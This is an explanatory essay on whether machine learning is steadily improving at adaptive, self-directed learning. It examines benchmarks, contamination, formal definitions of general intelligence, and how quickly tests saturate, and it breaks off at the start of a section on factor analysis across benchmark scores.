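# Is machine learning steadily getting better at adaptive, self-directed learning, and will the trend continue?

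## The claim and what it would take to support it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire abilities from data or experience, whereas older programs followed rules written by a person. For most of its history, the field built programs that could do only one thing, such as play chess. Some forecasters now argue that it has also made steady progress on harder tasks, in which a system has to learn something new and work out its own aims, and that this progress is a reason to expect more. AI100, a long-running study of artificial intelligence based at Stanford University, made an early version of the first claim in 2021. It reported progress toward generality in systems that learn in a "self-supervised or self-motivated way", in single systems that keep learning across many domains without extensive retraining, and in systems that adapt knowledge from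 one task to another.

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Scores on tests of machine-learning systems have risen steadily.
2. The rise includes tasks that demand adaptive, self-directed learning.
3. On those tasks the rise reflects growing generality (the ability to handle many kinds of task, including kinds the system and its developers did not prepare for) and not only wider training.
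4. So it is reasonable to expect further improvement at adaptive, self-directed learning.

A person can accept the scores and still reject the rest of the argument. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what a score is and how developers build the systems being scored.

### Benchmarks, training and prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, and GSM8K consists of maths problems that take several steps to solve. Nobody can test a system on every input it might meet, so a benchmark serves as a sample. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a high score indicates broader ability only if the system did not train on the benchmark's data and did learn the concepts behind the questions. Training on test items or close copies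 of them is called contamination. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces this term to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that they could not verify directly.

Most leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with a numerical strength, or weight, on every connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting those weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text supplies the right answer. The model doesn't choose anything in this process, so AI100's phrase combines two different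 things.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and penalties, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*). It has no answer to copy. A model learning chess this way plays games and adjusts after losing, instead of learning from text that shows the moves other players made. Developers of language models usually apply reinforcement learning after pre-training, and they choose what to reward, either outputs that people prefer or outputs that an automatic check can verify, as in mathematics and programming.

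All of this changes the weights. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model, but it can still learn something new. For example, a capable model given ten sentences in an invented language with their translations may translate an eleventh. Adapting to a task from material in the model's input, without changing its trained parameters, is called in-context learning. The model loses the skill when the ten sentences are removed from its input, unless the surrounding software has saved notes.

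The border is not always clear. ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 benchmark, consists of coloured grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The breakthrough method in a 2024 competition was test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights during the test. It reached 53.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark in the series. A forecaster who says "learning" could mean any of these processes, and progress in one is weak evidence about the others.

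### Equal scores, unequal learning

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. Suppose two systems learn the same invented game and both end up winning 80 per cent of their rounds, but System A needs 200 attempts to get there and System B needs 2 million. A benchmark that records only the win rate would rank them equally, even though A is 10,000 times more sample-efficient.

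The difference shows up if the designer changes the rules of the game and gives each system 1,000 attempts to recover. If both relearn at about their old pace, A will be back at 80 per cent after about 200 attempts, while B will have had only about 0.05 per cent of the practice it needs by the end.

A's advantage could still come partly from how its training is counted. If its developers had first trained it on 5 million rounds of similar games, the figure of 200 would include only the rounds that came after. The earlier rounds matter for judging whether machines have become better learners, though not for a customer who just wants a system that adapts quickly to this game.

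A system that needs few attempts may still need a lot of computation. If A computes for an hour before each of its 200 attempts, and B for a tenth of a second before each of its roughly two million, A uses 200 hours of computing and B about 56. B then has better compute efficiency (how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of skill), despite its much worse sample efficiency. Claims that learning has become "more efficient" often don't specify which of these improved.

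### Inferring a goal and choosing one

"Self-directed" is similarly loose, because it can refer to goal inference or goal selection. Goal inference is working out an aim that somebody fixed but did not state. If you arrive to help a friend with dinner and the friend is out, but there are chopped onions on the counter and a cookbook open at a soup recipe, you can infer that the friend wants soup. Goal selection is choosing which aim to pursue when nobody has fixed one, as you would if the friend had left a full fridge and a note reading "cook whatever you like, or don't".

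An inferred goal can be wrong, because the friend wanted soup and a curry would be a mistake. When choosing a goal, there is no correct answer to check against. Goal inference is therefore far easier to benchmark, and good scores on it are only weak evidence of the ability to choose goals well.

Researchers do not always distinguish goal-setting from goal inference. ARC Prize Foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities its newest benchmark tests, and describes the agent as deciding what to target from its "own intrinsic drive" and cues in the environment. But the designers have fixed a win condition for every level, and the agent has to discover it. That is goal inference as the term is used here, however hard the condition is to discover.

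Goal selection is closer to what autotelic agents do. Colas and colleagues use this term for agents that represent, generate and pursue their own goals. They point out that in the standard arrangement, the experimenter sets the goals and supplies the reward for each. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) describes an intermediate case, in which agents generate their own goals but people can steer them with demonstrations, instructions or feedback.

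### Where the argument can break

Scores can rise on most benchmarks without rising on adaptive tasks. From 2019 to 2024, more pre-training on more data raised language models' scores on one benchmark after another, but scores on the adaptive tasks in ARC-AGI-1 stayed low. They rose in late 2024 with reasoning systems, which produce intermediate steps before they answer. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, even the latest models with pre-training alone still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026. The Foundation's explanation is that pre-trained models only retrieve and blend patterns they have seen. It has a stake in that explanation because one of its co-founders designed the benchmark, but the scores diverged whether or not the explanation is right. In 2023, it would therefore have been a mistake to treat benchmark scores in general as a measure of adaptive learning. Some forms of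 adaptive learning are barely measured at all. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* mentions a lack of strong benchmarks for learning that continues over long periods.

The claim about generality is harder to check, because wider training and better learning can produce the same score. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) separated these effects on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. They compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of pre-training computation, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K, and retested them. The lead fell to about half a percentage point, too little to distinguish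 from zero. They also produced a lead of similar size by giving the additional training to some older models but not others.

Contamination in the strict sense probably doesn't explain the newer models' advantage. They had no advantage on two other benchmarks until the researchers recast the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, and then a gap of about the same size appeared. The newer models had apparently got better at a type of task. Adjusting for this removed their advantage, but models trained with more computation still scored higher. The result is also limited because exam questions are not adaptive tasks.

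The closest evidence on adaptive tasks concerns ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Their official test puzzles are private, which should prevent models from memorising the answers. But the ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have trained, deliberately or not, on so many similar puzzles that they need to adapt much less during the test. It cites a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt included neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The passage is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence of how much that exposure raised the model's score.

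In April 2026, when top models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Semafor reported that François Chollet, who designed the ARC series, expected any rapid improvement on the benchmark to represent real progress toward artificial general intelligence. Scores have since risen far above 1 per cent. That rise supports his conclusion only if we can rule out the kind of dense practice that the Foundation suspects on the earlier benchmarks.

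*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) connects this difficulty with an old puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before some future date and blue if first examined after it. The hypotheses differ only in what they predict for emeralds first examined after that date. Likewise, a run of rising puzzle scores fits both "getting better at unfamiliar problems" and "getting better at problems of a kind developers can generate in bulk". Testing on a sufficiently different kind of problem might show which is right, but testing on more puzzles of the same kind won't.

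Scores could keep rising even if the claim about generality fails. Developers can keep gathering data and building automatic checkers for one field after another, and ARC Prize Foundation expects industry to do that wherever the return justifies the cost. Forecasting how systems will handle situations nobody has prepared them for depends on the claim about generality, but forecasting next year's scores on programming tests does not.

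Even if generality has grown, it might stop growing, for instance if much of the growth came from a change of method, like the move to reasoning systems, that can produce only limited gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration.

The argument can also fail when every step has good evidence behind it. Reynolds argues that evidence for the separate steps does not add up to evidence for the whole argument, because studies can use the same word for different things. Vendors of legal research software advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries. The forecasters' argument could have the same problem. Its long record of steady improvement could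 come from exam questions, its evidence of adaptation from grid puzzles, and its evidence of self-direction from agents in simulated worlds, with only the word "learning" connecting them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the general rule that the more abstract the conclusion someone draws from a score, the stronger the supporting evidence has to be, and "better at adaptive, self-directed learning" is among the most abstract conclusions of this kind.

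### Three readings of "steady"

"Steady" can mean that scores never fall, that they rise at a constant rate, or that they rise predictably. Each set of invented scores below, in per cent, fits one of these meanings.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Implied for year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls back | 20 | 21 | 55 | 56 | 57 | Anything from 57 to 100 |
| Constant rate | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
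| Predictable (errors halve each year) | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 97.5 |

We learn almost nothing from the fact that scores never fall, because charts of AI progress usually plot the best result so far, which stands even if this year's systems do worse. A constant rate of improvement is much more informative, but it cannot last on a test with a maximum score. The series in the table would reach 100 in year 9, and real benchmarks flatten before that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes many leading models bunched in the high 80s on MMLU. This is a case of saturation, where the best systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them, so a flat curve there mostly reflects the limits of the test.

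Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. The yearly gain can shrink or grow, but it must follow a predictable rule. *What can be forecast?*, a chapter from a forecasting textbook, similarly says that forecasters rarely assume the environment will stay the same, and normally assume it will keep changing in the same way.

A regular past trend does not guarantee that this assumption holds. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, recommends pure extrapolation for stable situations and considers it less suitable when the forecaster expects large structural changes. He gives the example of US petrol prices, which rose between 1962 and 1981. When he adjusted them for inflation, most of the upward trend disappeared, except for a jump from 1979 to 1981, which he attributed to collusion among oil producers. Anyone who extended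 the original curve was therefore mainly forecasting inflation. Rising benchmark scores can likewise reflect a mix of things, including more computation, more practice on the type of task tested, and better learning, but the argument is only about better learning.

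## Formal definitions of general and self-directed learning

Several researchers have tried to define machine intelligence precisely enough to measure it. Their definitions differ on whether a system that does better because it had more training has become more general, and the forecasters' argument depends on the answer.

### Reward across every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defines each part of that idea mathematically. It uses the reinforcement learning set-up, in which the environment returns an observation and a reward after each of the agent's actions. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it guesses correctly. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the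 coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
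- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine" (an idealised computer). A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A long random string has high complexity because no short program prints it.
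- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight on that environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An expected reward of 0.8 in an environment of 3 bits adds 0.1 to the agent's score, while even a perfect 1.0 in an environment of 10 bits adds only about 0.001.

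Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, therefore gets a very low score. It gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. Legg and Veness tried to build a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They describe the original as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that calculations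 can approach its value but may never reach it.

A deeper problem is that an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine. If a machine has a one-word command for chess, then chess is a simple environment on that machine, and Deep Blue scores much higher. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without such a restriction the effect can be arbitrarily large. For any behaviour that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, they showed how to build a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from that behaviour. On the machine built for doing nothing, an agent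 that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Similarly, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on one machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter (a co-author of the original definition) call these contrived machines unnatural, but they also report that nobody had found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Whether this year's system beats last year's could therefore depend on a choice of machine that has no agreed basis. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is the reason for weighting by simplicity at all.

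### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, rather than as skill itself. People have to learn chess, so when a person plays well, we can infer that they are good at learning and could probably learn other difficult things. Chollet points out that the same inference fails for machines, because developers can give a machine as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or using unlimited training data.

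In simplified form, each task contributes the following to a system's score:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over the courses of training the system might go through, then over all the tasks in a chosen range, with more weight on tasks we value more. Chollet thinks the range has to be chosen. He would measure machines on tasks that matter to people, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds.

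Skill is how well the system does on the task after training. Chollet measures the other three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. If a quick learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 steps of a course and a slow learner needs 100, experience includes only those 10 steps for the quick learner but all 100 for the slow one.

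Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is not provided by the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. Chollet uses points on a line to show how such a program can fail on new data. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

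His formula uses a stricter version of this quantity, which he calls "developer-aware". This version also subtracts whatever the system contained at the start, including anything its developers put there, so a situation is new only to the extent that neither the system nor its developers had prepared for it.

Here are three invented learners that reach the same skill on the same task:

| Learner | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
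|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Well prepared | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The slow learner scores half as high as the quick one because it needed twice as much information in total. The well-prepared learner had the same total as the slow learner but gets only a third of its score, because less of the task was new to it. Prior knowledge lowers the score by adding to the total information in the denominator and by reducing how much of the task counts as new in the numerator.

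Nobody can fill in this table for a real model, because Chollet's quantities, like K, depend on shortest programs. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) argues that the variables in both definitions are too hard to measure. Chollet's practical advice is to compare systems with similar prior knowledge on tasks that neither the systems nor their developers have seen, and to limit how much practice the systems get. He designed the ARC puzzles to follow this advice.

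The formula also has no term for computation, so a system can improve on Chollet's measure without becoming more compute-efficient. He says other definitions could include computation, time and energy, and he doesn't claim that his is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, takes the reasonable middle position that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to it.

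### Success up to a level of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, look at how a system's successes are distributed. They call a system fully general if it succeeds on all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. Capability is a separate quantity, roughly the height of that level. Both are properties of an individual system, unlike the common factors that statisticians extract from the scores of a whole population.

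Suppose two systems take a test with four bands of difficulty, and their success rates in per cent are as follows:

| System | Easiest band | Second band | Third band | Hardest band | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Scattered | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Steady and Scattered have the same average, but only Steady is general in this sense. You could predict which tasks Steady will solve from their difficulty alone, while knowing the difficulty doesn't help you predict which ones Scattered will solve.

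Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate generality from a plot of success rate against difficulty. Here, difficulty runs from 0 to 4, one unit per band. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve, which is 2 for both systems. M is the area under the curve of success rate times difficulty. It is 2 for Steady and 4 for Scattered, since more of Scattered's successes lie at high difficulty. The spread is √(2M − Ψ²), which is 0 for Steady and 2 for Scattered. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so Steady's is infinite and Scattered's is 0.5.

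An agent that fails some tasks completely can be more general than one that gets something right on every task, even though the second looks more general at first. In the paper's example, two such agents both average 62.5 per cent over six tasks. Sorting the questions by difficulty and subject shows that the agent with no complete failures got every question in one subject wrong. The other agent, which failed two tasks completely, was reliable on the easy questions and did sharply worse on harder ones.

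Generality in this sense is distinct from capability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which uses an earlier form of the metric, compares an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to difficulty 2. They are equally general, though the first is more capable. A system could therefore become much more capable without becoming more general. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people and 12 programs on letter-series puzzles, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series that fitted their method and failed easy ones that didn't. On another benchmark, simple trial-and-error learning programs were more general than humans of similar capability.

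All of this requires a scale of difficulty, and the results can change with the scale. The researchers analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers, using two reasonable measures of how hard each flower is to classify, and a different program was the most general under each measure. The problem would be worse for a test that mixes law and programming questions, because it is unclear what would make two such questions equally hard. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that evaluators need only this kind of generality, and that assuming an "intelligence" behind the curve adds nothing to what the curve shows, but evaluators would still need a scale of difficulty to measure generality.

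*Defining AI Agents* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2026) uses a simpler measure of breadth, grading AI agents on five levels by the number and diversity of tasks they master, up to the entire range of human cognitive tasks. Developers could move a system up these levels by preparing it for one field after another.

### Goals that nobody else set

In each of these definitions, someone other than the system sets the goal. Legg and Hutter's environments supply the rewards, Chollet's tasks come with a scoring function, and Hernández-Orallo's curves record correct answers. The definitions come closest to self-direction when the system has to infer the goal. Legg and Hutter note that an animal or machine that a tester can guide only by rewards has to learn what the task is as well as solve it, and the test results don't separate the two abilities.

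Research on goal selection usually starts from intrinsic motivation, the drive to do something for its own sake. Programmers imitate it by having an agent calculate its own reward, for example when it reaches a situation it has rarely seen or gets better at something. Colas and colleagues define autotelic agents as those that generate both their own goals and the signals from which they learn to reach them. A robot arm with some blocks in front of it, for instance, might pick "red block on blue block" as a goal, try it, check the result itself and adjust.

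An autotelic agent can do all of this and still get nowhere. The arm might choose to nudge the same block for ever and succeed every time. Judging whether self-directed learning leads anywhere takes some outside standard, and one candidate is open-endedness, as Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it. A system produces a series of artefacts, such as designs or strategies, and an observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

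- Novelty: however much the observer has seen, and whichever later artefact T you pick, a still later one, T′, is harder to predict, so that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more of the series makes any given later artefact easier to predict, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ is larger than t.

A television showing random static does not meet the novelty criterion, because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, later patterns are no harder to predict. If the television keeps switching between unrelated kinds of static, the surprises continue, but it does not meet the learnability criterion, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict later ones.

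Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn anything from the designs, or for an alien who knows so much about aerospace that nothing in them is new.

Their main real example is AlphaGo, a program that learned Go partly by playing against itself. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied its play got better at playing against it. Another example is AdA, an agent that learned games in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. The novelty began to plateau after about a month of training, so the researchers call AdA open-ended only for that period. They all worked at Google DeepMind, which built both systems, though the plateau they reported does not flatter the company. They also argued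 that large models trained on fixed collections of data were not yet open-ended.

AlphaGo is open-ended even though its designers fixed its only goal, which was to win at Go. The robot arm that nudges one block selects all of its goals but is not open-ended. Evidence that a system is open-ended is therefore not evidence that it selects its own goals, or vice versa.

### Whether more training should count against a system

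Suppose a developer keeps a model's learning method the same but trains it on 100 times as much data, and it now passes 70 tests out of 100, up from 40. The definitions lead to different conclusions about the new model:

| Definition | Has the model improved? |
|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Yes, if it gained reward in some environments and lost none elsewhere. The amount of training is irrelevant. |
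| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Perhaps not. The score can fall if the new data covered the tests, and it rises if the model now learns unfamiliar tasks from less. |
| Generality up to a level of difficulty | Yes, if the 30 new passes fill gaps among the easier tests. No, if they are scattered among the hardest. |
| Autotelic learning | No change. People set all 100 tests. |
| Open-endedness | The scores don't settle it. An observer would have to follow what the model produces over time. |

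Even the improvement that universal intelligence registers could be very small, because tests that people write tend to be complicated environments, which it gives tiny weights.

Chollet's answer depends on what the extra data taught the model. He distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a fair comparison should hold equal, from strategies for learning, which he regards as part of intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective, because knowing things helps you learn. For example, the model that can translate an invented language after seeing ten sentences got that ability from its pre-training. You could say that it knows a lot about languages, in which case the training should count against it, or that it has learned how to learn languages, in which case the training shouldn't. The definition doesn't specify which description to use, which is probably the hardest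 part of applying it to current systems.

Legg and Hutter think that how a system got its abilities doesn't matter. They discuss a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. If such a table let a machine succeed in a wide range of environments, they would be content to call it intelligent, because what matters in practice is "how well something works". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives an example that supports their view, though it is about the limits of AIXI. You would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system would be a better choice because its developers prepared it for driving, even though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

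Chollet agrees up to a point. He says skill is the right thing to measure when the task, exactly as specified, is all we want from the system. He also doesn't regard prior knowledge as a defect, since evolution gave people useful assumptions about objects, numbers and other agents that let them learn quickly. He objects to treating skill gained from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data as a sign of what the system could learn next.

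For forecasting, Chollet's argument is stronger. Legg and Hutter can ignore how a system learned because their measure includes its performance in every environment, so a table that covered only some environments would score lower for failing in the rest. But a real benchmark has a limited number of tests. If it has 100, a table of the 100 answers passes them all, and its score is no evidence of how it would do on another test. When nobody can run the remaining tests, the way a system acquired its skill is some of the best evidence about how it would do on them. The experiments in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* put human judges in this position. The judges saw a single example of each agent's behaviour and had to estimate from its program how well it would handle other inputs.

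## Benchmark records and the evidence for a common ability

Thirty years ago it was easy to tell where a game program's skill came from, because its programmers had supplied most of it. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it judged positions with rules that engineers and chess experts had tuned for chess alone. Other teams built Chinook for draughts and Logistello for Othello. TD-Gammon was unusual in learning backgammon mostly by playing against itself. The programs shared some ideas, such as searching ahead through possible moves, but none could make a legal move in any other game.

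A single system can now do far more tasks than one could then. Whether this counts as growing generality depends partly on whether the tasks share a learning algorithm, trained weights, or neither.

### From one program per game to one model for many tasks

In 2015, DeepMind, Google's AI company, published an agent that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. The researchers used the same algorithm, network design and settings for every game, but they trained a new network for each one, on about 38 days' worth of play, so training on Breakout did not help with Pong. The agent reached at least three-quarters of a professional game tester's score in 29 of the games. It made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before scoring any points.

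AlphaZero (2017) used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go, starting from the rules and improving by playing against itself. MuZero (2019) didn't need the rules because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves, and it could also learn 57 Atari games. The algorithm now worked on a wider range of games, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each one, so each trained system remained about as narrow as Deep Blue.

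OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a language model that used one set of weights for every task. Its developers tested it on more than two dozen datasets, including translation, question answering and arithmetic, by putting a description of the task and usually a few examples into the input. They called this few-shot learning, a form of in-context learning. GPT-3 often did worse than models built for a single task, and it did little better than guessing on some tests that involve comparing two sentences.

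DeepMind's Gato (2022) extended the use of one set of weights beyond language tasks. The same network played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. However, it learned by imitating recordings, mostly of specialist agents that researchers had already trained on one task at a time. Gato showed that a single network could store many skills, but the specialist agents had done most of the trial-and-error learning.

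Current models cover a much wider range of tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI claims leading results in computer use, programming, science and professional work, and describes the model filling in online forms, organising a calendar, analysing scientific data and building a website. These are the vendor's own claims, but outside testers also find great breadth. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the updated GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026 on tests of scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes, and planning for robots, and second on physics reasoning and factual knowledge.

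| System | Tasks | Shared across tasks | What a new task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s game programs | One game each | Neither algorithm nor weights | A new program |
| Atari agent (2015) | 49 games | Algorithm | A newly trained network |
| AlphaZero (2017) and MuZero (2019) | 3 board games, plus 57 Atari games for MuZero | Algorithm | A newly trained network |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Dozens of language tasks | Algorithm and weights | Instructions or examples in the input |
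| Gato (2022) | 604 tasks | Algorithm and weights | Usually recordings of an expert and more training |
| Current general models | Too many to list | Algorithm and weights | Often only instructions and suitable software around the model |

The direction is clear, but the second column measures it poorly. More than 200 of Gato's tasks were levels in the same simulated 3D world, which could reasonably count as one kind of task. The last column is more informative. Setting a system up for a new task used to take months of programming or weeks of training, and now it may take a paragraph of instructions. The table doesn't show how many of the tasks a current model handles were new to it, since its developers may have prepared it for them during training.

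### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Most benchmark designers were not trying to measure generality. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces modern practice to the 1980s, when critics accused the field of falling for glamorous theories instead of looking at actual performance. Researchers wanted to show how useful a method was in practical applications. A benchmark can show this only until it saturates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

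When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from experts in many academic fields, came out in January 2025, the best models scored below 10 per cent. By November 2025, Google had reported 37.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro without tools such as web search. A year later, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a test called HLE-Diamond.

Scores started low partly by design, because the organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time failed. A new model of about the same ability could therefore score higher simply by failing different questions. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts the answers to about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology questions.

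FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated even faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched it in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best score then was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

These two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of problems across all of FrontierMath's tiers. A model could have solved every sound problem in the original set and still lost marks on the faulty ones, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But the corrections can't plausibly account for most of the 93-percentage-point rise. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

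This kind of rise is hard to predict from the scores alone. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were far beyond any existing model, but warned that these difficulty estimates were probably too high. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores show that the test is hard but give little information about how hard. FrontierMath Tier 4, which Ho and colleagues gave as an example of a very difficult benchmark, saturated nine months later.

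### When test items leak or break

SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model has to change the project's code, and an automatic check shows whether the change works. OpenAI helped prepare this version in 2024 by having programmers screen the problems, and developers soon treated it as a standard measure of coding ability.

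In February 2026, OpenAI stopped supporting the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew its support for that too later in the year.

The two defects make each other worse. The audit figures imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, have faulty checks. A good programmer who has never seen these problems could write correct code and still fail, for instance because the check expects a function name that the instructions don't mention. A model that saw the original fix in its training data might know the name. So once scores are high, further gains could come disproportionately from models that remember the answers,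 and the top scores would then keep rising even if programming ability did not.

The curve is more trustworthy at lower scores. A model that solves half of the problems is almost certainly better at programming than one that solves a tenth of them, even if it remembers some of the answers from training. But leaked and faulty problems distort the latest scores most, and those are the scores forecasters care most about.

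### One factor behind many scores

If individual benchmarks saturate and stop being useful, looking at many of them together might help. Psychologists did something similar with people in the early twentieth century. Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he developed factor analysis to test whether a single underlying trait could explain this. He called the trait the general intelligence factor, or g.

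Here are some invented scores for four models, in per cent:

| Model | Law | Maths | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

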